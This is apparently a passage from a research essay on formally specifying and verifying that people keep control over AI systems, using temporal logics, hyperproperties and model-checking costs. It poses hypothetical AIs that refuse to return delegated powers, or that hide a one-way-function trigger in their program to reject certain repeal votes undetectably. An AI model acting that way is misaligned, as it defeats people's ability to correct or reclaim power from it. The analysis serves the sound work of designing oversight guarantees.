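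Their second counterexample is a board of seven switches that do not affect any of a person's four possible goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which allows 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of capacity. Another interface allows only 13 histories, about 3.7 bits, but lets the person attain any of the four goals. An assistant that maximised capacity would choose the switchboard and leave the person unable to attain any of them.

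### Getting what one would have wanted

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore start from goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, let *C*(*g*) be the probability of attaining it if the person pursued it, with later success counting for less. The person's power is

log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²,

where the sum is over all the possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they suggest 2.) If the person can attain any one of *k* goals for certain, this comes to log₂ *k* bits. The AI does not need to know which goal the person actually has, but it needs a model of how people would act on each one.

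If the possible goals are plan 0 and plan 1 next year, and we ignore the discount for delay, people in A have 1 bit of power and people in C have 0. If the AI always does the opposite of the vote, straightforward voters can attain neither goal and get the lowest possible score. Votes are equally useless in C and under the fair coin, but C ranks higher because more reliable outcomes raise the score. The measure is therefore not a pure measure of influence.

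Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how the two approaches relate: a guarantee that people can attain a range of incompatible goals also guarantees influence. If people can reliably attain each of four incompatible goals, an observer can infer from the outcome which one they pursued. That is 2 bits of information, and it can only have reached the outcome through their actions, so the capacity is at least 2 bits. But a guarantee of capacity does not ensure that anyone can attain any goal, as the switchboard and the reversed votes show.

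The result depends on which goals are listed. A list that omitted plan 0 would make C look maximally free. Taking each goal in turn also leaves out how people came to have their actual goal. A society whose rulers had chosen the voters' preferences could score as well as A if voters with other preferences would also have got their way.

### Assistants that leave people room

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. Such assistants often write long blocks of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The method trains on existing programs, using a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the next step becomes uncertain, which is probably where the programmer has a real choice.

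The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent less of the code they had accepted. This is good evidence that the assistant was more useful, but the study did not measure control directly. Predictability is also only a rough guide to importance. A standard security setting can matter a great deal even though it is easy to predict, and a variable name that matters little can be hard to predict.

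Raising one person's influence may lower another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small simulated grids. An assistant moved boxes to maximise a user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and on the same grids the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective.

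The simulated people did not adapt or fight back, and scarce space makes conflict likely, so these rates do not carry over to offices or countries. But the experiment illustrates a loss that measures of reachability can miss. A place on the grid can remain reachable because the assistant might clear the way, even if the bystander cannot influence whether it does. The same is true of plan 0 in System B.

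A specification therefore has to state whose influence it protects and how to weigh one person's against another's. Adding up the bits would permit an assistant to take all of one person's power if someone else gained slightly more. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the least powerful people the most weight. In a simple version, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0, while one person with 2 bits and another with none score about −0.32.

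## Whether a richer description of the state removes the problem

Loss of control might look like a property of histories only because the states in the voting examples contain just a vote and a plan. Suppose the state also contains a variable *r* that names the rules in force (A, B or C). The predicate *r* = A then picks out the one system that people control, and it is true or false of a single state. A critic can argue more generally that what people can still bring about depends on how things are now and on the laws by which they change, so a complete enough description of the present must settle whether people are in control.

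The critic is largely right. Verification engineers routinely turn conditions on whole histories into invariants by adding to the state whatever information the conditions depend on. How much this supports the critic's case depends on where the added information comes from.

### Storing the past

Take the bound that lets human influence *h* fall at most 10 percent below its starting value, which no condition on the current share can express. Now let the state be (*h*, *h*₀), where *h*₀ receives the value of *h* in the first year and never changes. The bound becomes the state predicate

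*h* ≥ 0.9 *h*₀,

which is false of (45, 60) and true of (45, 40). The bound of 5 percent in any ten years needs more storage. The state has to hold the last ten values of *h*, because once the highest of them is more than ten years old, the next highest becomes the standard of comparison.

Computer scientists call *h*₀ a history variable. Abadi and Lamport (1988) define it in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* as an extra part of the state that records past information without affecting the other parts. Every step of the enlarged system must match a step of the original or leave the original state unchanged, and every step that was possible before must remain possible. They prove that the two systems then have the same visible behaviour. They also prove that for every safety property there is a state machine that generates exactly the runs that satisfy it. Each state of the machine they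 construct consists of the current situation and the entire past.

Storing the entire past is rarely necessary. Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986) shows that, for any temporal formula, one can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. For a safety property, a simpler automaton can run alongside the system as a monitor and enter an alarm state once a violation has occurred. The property then becomes an invariant of the combined system, namely that the monitor is never in its alarm state. For the rule that the plan stays at 1 unless and until someone votes for 0, the monitor needs only one bit, *y*, which is true once anyone has voted for 0, this year or earlier. The rule becomes the invariant *p* ∨ *y*.

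Even liveness properties, which no finite history can violate, reduce to invariants if the model is finite. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, use the fact that an infinite run of a finite model must return to some earlier state. Suppose we want to prove that people always regain control eventually. We add a slot into which the model may copy its current state once, at any time, and a flag that records whether people have regained control. The property holds exactly if the model can never return to the state in the slot while the flag is off. Biere and colleagues illustrate the method with a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and should eventually reach −1. The check fails as soon as the counter returns to a saved value.

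This result considerably strengthens the critic's case, but the new predicate has an odd meaning. A community that returns to the saved state without having regained control may still regain it the next year. The return shows only that the model allows another run in which the community repeats the same loop forever and never regains control. The method also requires a finite model. If influence can take any value and falls by 1 percent a year, no state ever recurs.

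A history variable cannot distinguish A from C after a century in which everyone voted for 1, because it stores only what happened, not what people could have done.

### Marking the states with a way back

Ability concerns possible futures, and we can work out from the rules which futures each state leaves open. For example, a society might have five possible states, with the following steps between them.

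| State | People's share of decisions | Possible next states | Way back to self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rule | 60 percent | Self-rule, Advised | Already there |
| Advised | 45 percent | Self-rule, Dependent | Yes, marked in round 1 |
| Dependent | 30 percent | Advised, Managed | Yes, marked in round 2 |
| Managed | 30 percent | Managed, Sealed | No |
| Sealed | 5 percent | Sealed | No |

We calculate the last column by working backward from the recovered states, here only Self-rule. We mark these first. In each round, we then mark every state that can lead directly to a marked state, and we stop when a round adds nothing. Round 1 adds Advised and round 2 adds Dependent. Round 3 adds nothing, because Managed leads only to itself and to Sealed. With finitely many states the procedure always ends, since every round but the last marks at least one new state. *Automatic Verification of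 Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an efficient procedure for checking branching-time formulas by labelling states this way.

The marks distinguish states that a measure of influence does not. People make 30 percent of decisions in both Dependent and Managed, so no minimum share can allow one and forbid the other. The branching-time requirement that a way back always exists is now the invariant that every reachable state is marked. The invariant fails here because Dependent can lead to Managed. A safeguard that blocked this one step would make the invariant hold, and would need to check only the current state and the proposed next one.

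This gives the critic more than a history variable does, because it adds nothing to the state. The predicate is just a list of three allowed states. (Whose recovery counts is a separate choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, so officials and citizens may need different lists.)

But each list is calculated from one set of rules. The backward calculation marks the state (1, 1) in A, where a vote for 0 would lead to plan 0, but not in C, so no list of allowed pairs (*v*, *p*) is correct for both systems. The predicate *r* = A avoids this difficulty by specifying the rules, but somebody must first analyse all three sets of rules and find that A is the one to allow.

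The state could instead include a prediction about the future. Abadi and Lamport define a prophecy variable, the counterpart of a history variable, which holds a guess about what a run will do later. In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 and stops at some number up to 9, and the prophecy variable holds a predicted upper bound on the number of steps left. A state of the voting system could similarly contain the number of years until plan 0 next comes into force.

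That number would not describe an ability either, because if the voters in A are content with plan 1 forever, plan 0 never arrives, just as in C. The variable would also need a value for "never". When Abadi and Lamport remove the upper limit from their counter and let the prediction be any natural number, the model loses the run that counts forever, because no number fits it. To prevent this, they allow only finitely many predictions for each state. A modeller who overlooked this condition could delete the histories in which people never regain control, and so wrongly prove that people always regain it.

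### The same world with a different AI

Which steps in the table are possible depends partly on the AI. Suppose that moving from Dependent to Advised requires the AI to hand back powers when people ask. If the AI complies, this step is possible and Dependent has a way back. If the AI always refuses, Dependent leads only to Managed, and the backward calculation leaves Dependent unmarked. The two cases can have the same laws, institutions, past events and share of decisions made by humans until somebody asks for the powers back.

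The same is true of the voting systems. B's rules let the AI pick any plan, but if it always picks the plan people voted for, B becomes A. So whether a society in state (1, 1) is under human control can depend on the AI's policy.

The power measure proposed by Heitzig and Potham has this feature too. They write a person's ability to attain a goal as a function of the state and calculate it from the values in the possible next states, much like the marks. But this ability depends on the probabilities of different trajectories, which depend on the AI's policy and on how the person and everyone else behave. Installing a different AI can therefore change a state's value without changing anything in the state. Heitzig and Potham do not assume that people respond optimally to the AI's policy, because people cannot observe it.

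A specification writer can remove the dependence by marking a state only if people have some course of action that leads back to self-rule whatever the AI does. These marks depend on what the AI could do, not on what it would do, so they stay valid when developers replace its policy. But the specification then rejects Dependent even for an AI that has been proved to comply, and it rejects every state of B's world in which plan 0 is not already in force. Few states may pass if the AI has wide powers. A guarantee that relies on the AI's policy being trustworthy has to take that policy as an input, as the function ψ(π, *m*) in guaranteed-safe AI does.

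The critic can also reply by putting the AI's program into the state. The state then determines the policy, and "this program, in this world, leaves people a way back" is a state predicate. That is correct, but people may be unable to tell whether the predicate is true. Suppose an AI honours every repeal vote unless a certain function of the ballot's wording equals a number stored in its program. Suppose also that the function is one-way, meaning easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone may read the whole program, yet nobody can find out in a reasonable time whether some wording would trigger a refusal. For programs with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem rules out any general algorithm that decides such questions about behaviour from the program's text.

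Neither point prevents a proof about a particular program. Developers could make such a proof easier by giving the power of repeal to a small separate mechanism whose code people can analyse completely. The proof would also have to show that the AI cannot disable or bypass the mechanism, which is again a claim about what could happen next.

### Two histories in one state

Conditions that compare runs seem further from the critic's reach, but many of them reduce to invariants as well. Take the requirement that plans agree in any two runs for as long as the votes do. In the pair system, made of two copies with states (*v*, *p*, *v*′, *p*′), add a bit *d* that becomes true once the votes have differed. The requirement is now the invariant

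*d* ∨ (*p* ↔ *p*′).

A's pair system always satisfies this, but B's does not. The automata that Finkbeiner and colleagues built for *k*-safety work on the same principle.

Comparing two copies of a system can be simpler than recording its past, as the example of PharOS shows. PharOS is a commercial system in which many software agents exchange messages under real-time constraints. Its designers wanted each agent to behave the same way regardless of the order in which the scheduler ran the agents' actions. An earlier team proved this for a high-level model by adding a variable that stored every previous state and comparing the stored states with a complete infinite run. Lamport and Schneider (2021) avoid that variable in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (TLA is a temporal logic for describing concurrent systems). They run two copies of the model, match the agent's steps in one copy to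 its steps in the other, and reduce the claim to the invariant that the agent is always in the same state in both.

The matching is necessary because the copies may proceed at different speeds. Lamport and Schneider compare a trace to a film of a run, in which repeating frames makes a scene last longer without changing the story. We can repeat frames in either film until the corresponding steps line up. Two political histories would need similar matching. If people get the same reform in both, but two years later in one, comparing the histories by calendar year will show a difference that may not matter.

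Formally, the pair construction proves the critic right, because every *k*-safety hyperproperty becomes an invariant of a system made of *k* copies. But a state of the pair system describes two societies with different histories, at most one of which is real, so no single society could be in that state. If the pair system can reach a state in which equal votes have led to different plans, the fault lies in the rules that allow both histories. An inspector who examined either society alone might find nothing to identify as the fault.

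### Runs that someone has to find

A specification that guarantees influence has to require that another run exists. To prove this, someone has to show how to construct that run, because checking that no pair of runs reaches a forbidden state does not establish that it exists.

Generalized noninterference is a convenient test because it requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the votes of the first and the plans of the second. Lamport and Schneider prove conditions like this one with a refinement mapping, a rule that gives the state of the third run at each moment from the current states of the other two. In B, the rule can take the vote from the first run and the plan from the second. Since B allows a step from any state to any other, the resulting sequence is always a possible run. Given this rule, the claim is again an ordinary one about the steps of a combined system.

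Influence in A works similarly. From any run, we construct a second by reversing the first vote and copying all the later ones. The two runs then have different plans in the second year, although the AI's policy and every chance event are the same in both. Once we fix this rule for constructing the second run, "the plans differ in year two" is a condition on a single state of the pair system, but the rule does not appear in any state of A.

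Some true claims have no rule that uses only the present. Suppose a specification requires that people could always have acted a year sooner, in the sense that for every run there is another with each vote moved one year earlier:

∀π. ∃π′. G (*v*(π′) ↔ X *v*(π)).

This holds in A, because every sequence of votes is possible. But someone who constructs the second run year by year has to choose its first vote before seeing the second vote of the original. Finkbeiner describes such constructions as a game in which one player chooses the original run and the other must answer each move after seeing only a finite part of that run. The second player may have no winning strategy even though a suitable second run always exists. A prophecy variable that contains next year's vote solves the problem here, and suitable prophecy variables make the method complete for finite systems. *Software Verification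 of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) extended the strategy approach to software with infinitely many states.

People may therefore have influence even when no one has found a strategy. Whoever writes the proof may not have stored the right information, and they can't tell from the original description of the state what that information is.

Other comparisons have no fixed limit on the number of runs. With *k* copies of a system, one can check that it never reveals all *k* shares of a secret across its runs. If the rule covers secrets with any number of shares, no fixed number of copies is enough, although a finite number of runs is enough to prove any given violation.

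Requirements about averages are harder still. Suppose that, averaged over all possible runs, people must get the plan they vote for at least 90 percent of the time. No finite collection of runs can prove a violation, because the remaining runs could raise the average. Lamport and Schneider note that conditions about the probability of a system's behaviour need a probability measure on its runs. If the model includes the probability of each step, a backward calculation can attach the expected result to the starting state. But that number summarises the whole set of runs, and it changes whenever a change in the AI's policy changes the odds.

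### What the present state determines and what people can read from it

The strongest version of the thesis, that no state predicate can express loss of control, is false, because a sufficiently rich state can contain the relevant past, the rules, the AI's program and even a second copy of the system. The critic may also be right that every fact about control ultimately rests on the present state of the world and its laws, and none of the examples shows otherwise.

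The thesis still holds as a claim about how to obtain the predicate. A description of votes, plans, institutions and human influence at one time does not include the predicate. To construct it, an engineer has to decide which facts about the past to keep, work out which futures the rules and the AI's policy leave open, or find the run to compare with the actual one. Each of these tasks starts from a condition on traces or sets of traces. The engineer uses this condition to decide what to add to the description and to check whether the resulting predicate is correct.

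In a chess endgame, the position and the rules determine whether White can force a win. Programmers have listed the winning positions by working backwards from every checkmate, but a player without the list can't see the answer on the board and has to calculate it. The list also assumes that Black defends as well as possible. Against an opponent known to make a particular mistake, White can win positions that the list gives as draws, but a new opponent may not make that mistake. Similarly, if a list of states in which people remain in control relies on how one AI behaves, developers have to recalculate it after the AI is updated, even if nothing else in the world has changed.

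## What verification costs at each level

After an AI is updated, recalculating the states in which people remain in control may take a fraction of a second or exceed the capacity of any computer, depending mostly on the condition that defines those states. Invariants, trace properties and the requirement that a way back always exists take fairly little computation to check on a finite model. The computation needed rises steeply with quantifier alternation, which occurs when a specification requires that for every run there is another run of a certain kind. Most formulas for human influence have this form.

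### Twenty facts, a million states

A model checker is a program that decides whether a finite model satisfies a formula. Researchers usually express the computation it needs in terms of the number of states, which can mislead because that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a model describes a society by 20 yes-or-no variables, such as whether the courts can overrule the AI and whether people can still run the power grid without it. The model has 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and a twenty-first variable would double that.

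Self-composition multiplies the number of states again. Two copies of the model have 2⁴⁰ combined states, and three copies have 2⁶⁰. A program that uses one bit per state to record whether it has visited it, and visits a billion states per second, would need 128 GiB of memory and about 18 minutes to visit every state of two copies. For three copies, it would need 128 PiB and about 37 years.

| Copies | States | Memory | Time |
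|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10⁶ | 131 kilobytes | 1 millisecond |
| 2 | About 10¹² | 137 gigabytes | 18 minutes |
| 3 | About 10¹⁸ | 144 petabytes | 37 years |

Checking a specification that compares two runs is therefore practical for this model, but checking one that compares three is not, at least if the program has to visit every state.

Engineers often avoid visiting states one at a time by using symbolic methods, in which a short formula represents a large set of states. For example, "the courts can overrule the AI" represents half a million of them. A second copy then adds 20 variables to the formulas but does not necessarily multiply the work by a million. Finkbeiner describes one such tool, MCHyper, which joins several copies of a circuit to a small monitoring circuit and passes the result to an ordinary model checker. Symbolic methods are not guaranteed to work, because some sets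 of states have no short description.

### Costs without alternation

An invariant is violated when some path leads from a starting state to a forbidden one. A program that always guessed the next step of such a path correctly would need to store only the current state and the number of steps so far, which takes about 20 bits each for a million states. Because this memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the problem belongs to the complexity class called nondeterministic logarithmic space. Real programs can't rely on correct guesses, so they usually keep a record of visited states, which takes more memory. They still need to examine each state and each step between states only once.

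For a fixed LTL formula, verification is in the same complexity class. The checker converts the formula into an automaton, combines it with the system, and searches for a run that violates the formula. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so checking a very long specification takes a lot of computation, but specifications are usually much shorter than descriptions of the systems they apply to.

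Checking that a way back always exists, written AG EF ¬*p*, takes two passes over the model. The first is the backward marking, which starts here from the states with plan 0. In the second, the checker works forward from the starting states and looks for an unmarked state. More generally, the labelling procedure of Clarke, Emerson and Sistla takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Replacing AG EF ¬*p* with a cruder invariant saves very little computing time.

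HyperLTL formulas whose quantifiers are all universal can also be checked in logarithmic space. The nondeterministic program now follows two runs at once, so it stores two current states instead of one. Squaring the number of states only doubles its logarithm, so a check that takes a millisecond and one that takes 18 minutes fall in the same complexity class.

With one alternation, the memory can grow as a polynomial in the number of states. The formulas for noninference and influence belong here, and so does a direct requirement of control:

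∃π. ∀π′. G (*v*(π) ↔ *v*(π′)) → F ¬*p*(π′).

In words, some sequence of votes eventually brings in plan 0, whatever else happens. This holds in System A. It fails in B, where the AI may pick plan 1 forever; in C, which has no run with plan 0; and under the hidden coin, which could go against the voters every year.

With a second alternation, verification requires exponential space. Suppose people must have such a sequence of votes for each possible policy of the AI, possibly a different one each time. The specification then begins "for every policy there is a sequence of votes such that in every run", which switches quantifier twice. Each alternation after the first adds another exponential to the space required, according to Finkbeiner's survey.

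| Condition | Example | Cost in the number of states, for a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Influence never falls below 30 percent | Logarithmic space |
| LTL formula | The next plan always equals this year's vote | Logarithmic space |
| CTL formula | Plan 0 always remains reachable | Time proportional to the size of the model |
| HyperLTL, no alternation | Plans agree for as long as votes do | Logarithmic space |
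| HyperLTL, one alternation | Some sequence of votes brings in plan 0 whatever else happens | Polynomial space |
| HyperLTL, two alternations | For each AI policy, some sequence of votes does so | Exponential space |

The number of states is exponential in the number of variables, so the complexity in each row is one exponential higher when measured in variables instead of states. Logarithmic space in the number of states is polynomial space in the number of variables, and polynomial space in the number of states is exponential space in the number of variables.

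### Where the exponential comes from

The basic algorithm shows where the extra computation comes from. To check a formula of the form ∀π. ∃π′. ψ, where ψ is a condition that the two runs must satisfy together, the checker looks for a counterexample, which is a run π that doesn't satisfy ψ with any run π′.

1. It builds an automaton that reads two runs side by side and accepts the pairs that satisfy ψ.
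2. It combines this automaton with the model, so that π′ has to be a run the system can really produce.
3. It removes π′ from the input. The automaton now reads π alone and guesses a partner as it goes along.
4. It complements the automaton, which means building a new one that accepts exactly the runs the old one rejects. These are the runs for which every guess fails.
5. It combines the new automaton with the model again and searches for a run that it accepts. If there is none, the formula holds.

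Only step 4 causes an exponential increase in the number of states. Before it, the automaton accepts a run if one guess works. Afterwards, the automaton has to keep track of every guess to establish that none would have worked.

Complementing an automaton can greatly increase its number of states. Suppose an automaton reads a record of yearly votes and accepts if some vote differs from the vote ten years later. It can guess the year, store that year's vote, count to ten and compare, which takes 22 states. The complement accepts only if every vote equals the vote ten years later, so that the record repeats in a ten-year cycle. It must store the last ten votes, so it needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the gap is 20 years, the first automaton has 42 states and its complement needs more than a million.

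In the society with 20 variables, the partner run could be in any of 1,048,576 states, and many of them may be compatible with what π has done so far. The checker therefore has to track sets of possible states. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 such sets, a number with more than 315,000 digits, but a single set fits into 131 kilobytes, with one bit for each state. (Because runs are infinite, the checker also has to store a little more than the set.) It can generate the sets one after another and discard the earlier ones, so one alternation needs only polynomial space, although it may take exponential time. A second alternation would require complementing an automaton whose states are already such sets, and tracking all its possible states would take one bit for each set.

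When Clarkson and colleagues introduced HyperLTL in 2014, their prototype checked noninference and similar conditions on models with up to 10 states in about 10 seconds, but it could not handle models with 1,000. Later tools do much better, partly because they replace step 4 with a test of whether the automaton from step 3 accepts every run of the model. This often avoids building the whole complement, but the worst case is still exponential. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) still describes automatic verification with alternation as particularly challenging, and notes that some tools require the user to supply the partner run.

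### Contradictory requirements and automatic design

These results are all for checking an existing model. Before building one, a specification writer may want to know whether the requirements are consistent, meaning that at least one set of traces satisfies them all. Checking consistency is about as hard for HyperLTL formulas without quantifier alternation as it is for LTL, but it is undecidable for formulas of the form "for every run there is a run", so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

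No algorithm can decide in general whether requirements that relate runs to one another are consistent, because each run can require another, which requires a third, and so on without end. Suppose every run must contain exactly one year of plan 0, and for every run there must be another in which that year comes one year later. These two requirements are consistent, but only an infinite set of runs satisfies them, so testing finite sets one after another would never find a solution. More elaborate formulas can make each run describe one step of a computer's work and require another run that describes the next step. An algorithm that decided consistency could then decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible.

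If ψ is a safety property, a long enough search will at least find any contradiction, though it may never end if there is none. Producing an example is simpler. System A satisfies both the rule that the plan follows the vote and the requirement of influence, so the two are consistent. If someone adds ten more requirements and finds no example, they don't know whether the requirements conflict or a system that satisfies them all is just hard to find.

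Synthesis is more ambitious than checking because a program must design a system that satisfies a given specification. For HyperLTL, synthesis is undecidable even when a formula's only quantifiers are two universal ones. Two universal quantifiers are enough to require that a component act the same way in any two runs where it observes the same things, so that its actions depend only on what it observes. Such formulas can therefore express the problem of designing several components that each observe only part of the situation, which is known to be undecidable.

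The problem becomes decidable when the possible states and steps are fixed and finite in number. *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2020) starts from such a system, called a plant, and divides its steps into those a controller can prevent and those it cannot. The task is to remove preventable steps until the remaining system meets the specification. A computer could in principle try every combination, but 100 preventable steps give about 10³⁰ of them. If there are at least two quantifiers and all are universal, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed controller is quick to check but may be very slow to find. With one quantifier alternation, the problem needs polynomial space, as does checking whether a given system meets the specification.

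System B can serve as a plant (the system to be controlled) if people and the AI take turns. The controller cannot block votes, but it can block the AI's picks. Blocking every pick that differs from the last vote turns B into A. If the specification requires only that equal votes lead to equal plans, however, the controller may instead block every pick of plan 0, so that the plan is always 1 and the votes have no effect. If it also controlled the ballot, it could delete option 0 and produce System C. A specification with only universal quantifiers cannot prevent this, because removing runs never violates it. Protecting the voters' alternatives requires an existential quantifier, which takes more computation to verify.

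Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner's main example illustrates a different problem. A sender and a recipient exchange a message through a trusted third party, and each should receive evidence that the other took part. The specification requires that some exchange succeeds and that neither side can get its evidence without the other. In one correct design, the third party collects the message and both pieces of evidence before it passes any evidence on. But the specification also allows a design in which the third party hands out both pieces of evidence as soon as the sender has sent the message directly to the recipient, which the third party cannot observe. It allows this because the formula doesn't specify what the third party can see. A program asked to design an AI that returns power whenever people want it back could make the same mistake and produce a design that relies on wishes nobody has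 expressed.

### Comparing probabilities

Some requirements about probability can be checked without comparing runs. To check that a condition has at most a 1 percent chance of lasting more than 50 years, a program can work backward from year 50, assuming in each state the choice that makes the condition most likely to last. This takes 50 passes over the model.

Influence requires a comparison. For instance, one might require that, for every policy the AI might have, the probability of repeal is at least 90 percentage points higher after a vote for repeal than after a vote against, with the policy the same in both cases. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended the logic HyperPCTL to express such conditions. Its models are Markov decision processes, in which some steps depend on chance and others on choices that the model leaves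 open. A scheduler is a rule for making these choices, and formulas in the extended logic can quantify over schedulers.

An algorithm can check any HyperPCTL formula on a finite model that has no nondeterministic choices. Ábrahám and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable in general when the model has such choices. It becomes decidable if the schedulers, which resolve those choices, must be deterministic and memoryless. This restricted problem is NP-complete for formulas with a single "there is a scheduler" quantifier. That is still hard, since a model with two options in each of a million states has 2 to the power of a million such schedulers.

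Considering only schedulers without memory excludes behaviour that matters. In one of their examples, a system can at each step either move to a target or stay where it is. A scheduler without memory has the same chance of choosing the move at every step. If that chance is above zero, the system is certain to reach the target eventually, and otherwise it never does. To reach the target with probability one half, a scheduler must toss a coin at the first step and remember the result. Similarly, an AI that honours two repeal votes and refuses the third has to keep count. The modeller can put the count into the state, but a record of the last ten votes multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

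In *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah independently proved undecidability for a similar logic. One of their two procedures lets schedulers use a limited amount of memory. If it finds a suitable scheduler, the result is certain, but if it finds none, one with more memory might still exist.

### Looking fifty years ahead

Verification can take less computation if it covers only a fixed number of steps. In the bounded method of Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, a solver unfolds the model up to that limit. Requirements still unmet at the end count as failures when the aim is to prove the formula, and as successes when the aim is to refute it. A proof or refutation found this way also holds for the system without the limit, but often the solver finds neither.

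Suppose the horizon is 50 years. If plan 0 arrives in some run by year 30, then plan 0 is possible, and nothing after year 50 can change that. But even if the plan always follows the vote for 50 years, it might not in year 51, and the check would miss an exit that closes in year 60.

A limited period also removes loops from the model, since no run can return to an earlier year. A million states over 50 years give 50 million combinations of state and year. According to Finkbeiner, checking a formula with one alternation then falls from polynomial space to NP or coNP, the class in which counterexamples are quick to check. The complexity falls further, to logarithmic space, if the model is a tree in which different histories never lead to the same state. But using a tree is not worthwhile for a long period, because with two possible steps a year it has about 10¹⁵ branches after 50 years.

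If the specification has a deadline, the verification horizon can match it. Verifying that people can always recover within 50 years requires checking 50 years ahead from every state the system can reach, or from a larger set of states that includes these and is easier to describe. Checking only the system's first 50 years would miss cases where the need to recover arises later.

One can also limit the size of the model. Macedo and Pacheco check a system for reviewing conference papers, in which a reviewer should learn nothing about papers assigned only to others. With up to three reviewers and three papers, their tool confirms generalized noninterference if the editor decides on each paper from its own reviews, but finds a violation if the editor may also use reviews of other papers. Many design errors appear in such small cases, but the check would miss a leak that needed a fourth reviewer.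 Similarly, a check on a model of a society would miss a risk that arose only from a coalition of AI systems larger than any in the model.

### A recovery plan in place of a search

Much of the computation needed to check alternation goes into searching for the second run. If an engineer supplies a rule for constructing that run, the checker only has to confirm that the rule works. In the society with a million states, the checker would examine at most 10¹² pairs of states, plus any memory the rule needs. Without the rule, the basic algorithm might have to consider so many sets that their number has over 315,000 digits.

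For recovery from a loss of influence, the rule can be a plan for people to follow. Suppose the society that can move between Self-rule, Advised and Dependent has an AI that developers have proved will hand back powers on request. The plan is to ask for the powers back in either of the last two states. We give each state a number that limits the years recovery can take: 0 for Self-rule, 1 for Advised and 2 for Dependent. The checker looks only at single steps, confirming that whenever people follow the plan, every response the AI's policy allows leads to a state with a lower number. Since the numbers cannot fall below 0, recovery from Dependent takes at most two years.

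A written plan is also more practical than a proof that some path exists, because officials can read it, rehearse it and notice if it relies on a department that no longer exists. The Singapore Consensus describes loss of control as having "no clear path" back, and a path that only a model checker could find would hardly count as clear.

A failed plan proves little, because there may be a better one. A specification that accepts only societies with a particular plan will reject some in which people could recover in another way.

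Finding a plan is harder when people cannot see the whole state. If they can, the checker can find one by marking states backward, allowing for every response by the AI, and the computation needed stays proportional to the size of the model. But if two states look identical to people, and one calls for a strike and the other for a court case, no usable plan can prescribe a different action in each. The checker then has to track every state that people's observations allow, so it is again searching over sets of states, which takes exponential computation. Checking a plan that somebody has already written still takes little computation, because the checker only needs to follow it through the model.

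Prophecy variables can supply predictions when a rule can't use information from far enough ahead. Each yes-or-no prediction doubles the number of states, so predicting the next ten votes multiplies it by 1,024. The resulting proof may also be less useful to people. A proof that they could always have acted a year sooner uses next year's vote to construct the second run. This shows that the second run exists, but nobody at the time could have followed the rule for constructing it. Likewise, a proof of recovery that depends on prophecy doesn't give people a plan they can follow.

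### Powers that expire

Verification takes the least work when designers build the system so that a simple invariant guarantees the more complicated property. Suppose every power that people delegate to an AI has an expiry date no more than five years away. Let *c* be the number of years left. Each year *c* falls by 1, unless people vote to renew the power and reset *c* to 5. When *c* reaches 0, the power returns to people through a mechanism that the AI cannot influence.

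If people stop renewing a power, *c* reaches 0 within five years. The checker can verify this without searching for a way back, by confirming the invariant that *c* never exceeds 5 and the rule that *c* falls in every year without a renewal. Ten powers, each with six possible values of *c* from 0 to 5, have about 60 million combinations. But if the clocks run independently, the checker can examine them one at a time, which makes 60 cases.

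This condition is sufficient for a way back but not necessary. A community would fail it if its AI enforced a constitution with no expiry date, even if people could vote to repeal it every year and the AI would honour the vote. Like the stronger repeal requirement, the condition would also stop voters from delegating anything permanently.

If an AI's authority can be repealed, the AI keeps it until people repeal it, whereas if the authority expires, the AI loses it unless people renew it. Expiry protects people who have become passive or cannot agree, but it can also cause harm. A hospital's scheduling system might lapse because a legislature missed the renewal date, when nobody remembers how to draw up the schedule by hand. Long terms reduce this danger but lengthen the time before people can recover.

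The guarantee also covers only powers with a time limit. An AI that controls a bank's lending for five years may gain influence over the firms that borrow, and none of that influence expires. People who depend on an AI may also renew its powers every time, perhaps on its advice. The formal guarantee still holds because they could refuse, but their influence may keep declining.

### Cheaper proofs

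Complexity results describe the worst case for algorithms that must answer every question of a given kind. They do not limit how quickly someone might find a proof for one particular system, and AI has recently made proofs much easier to write.

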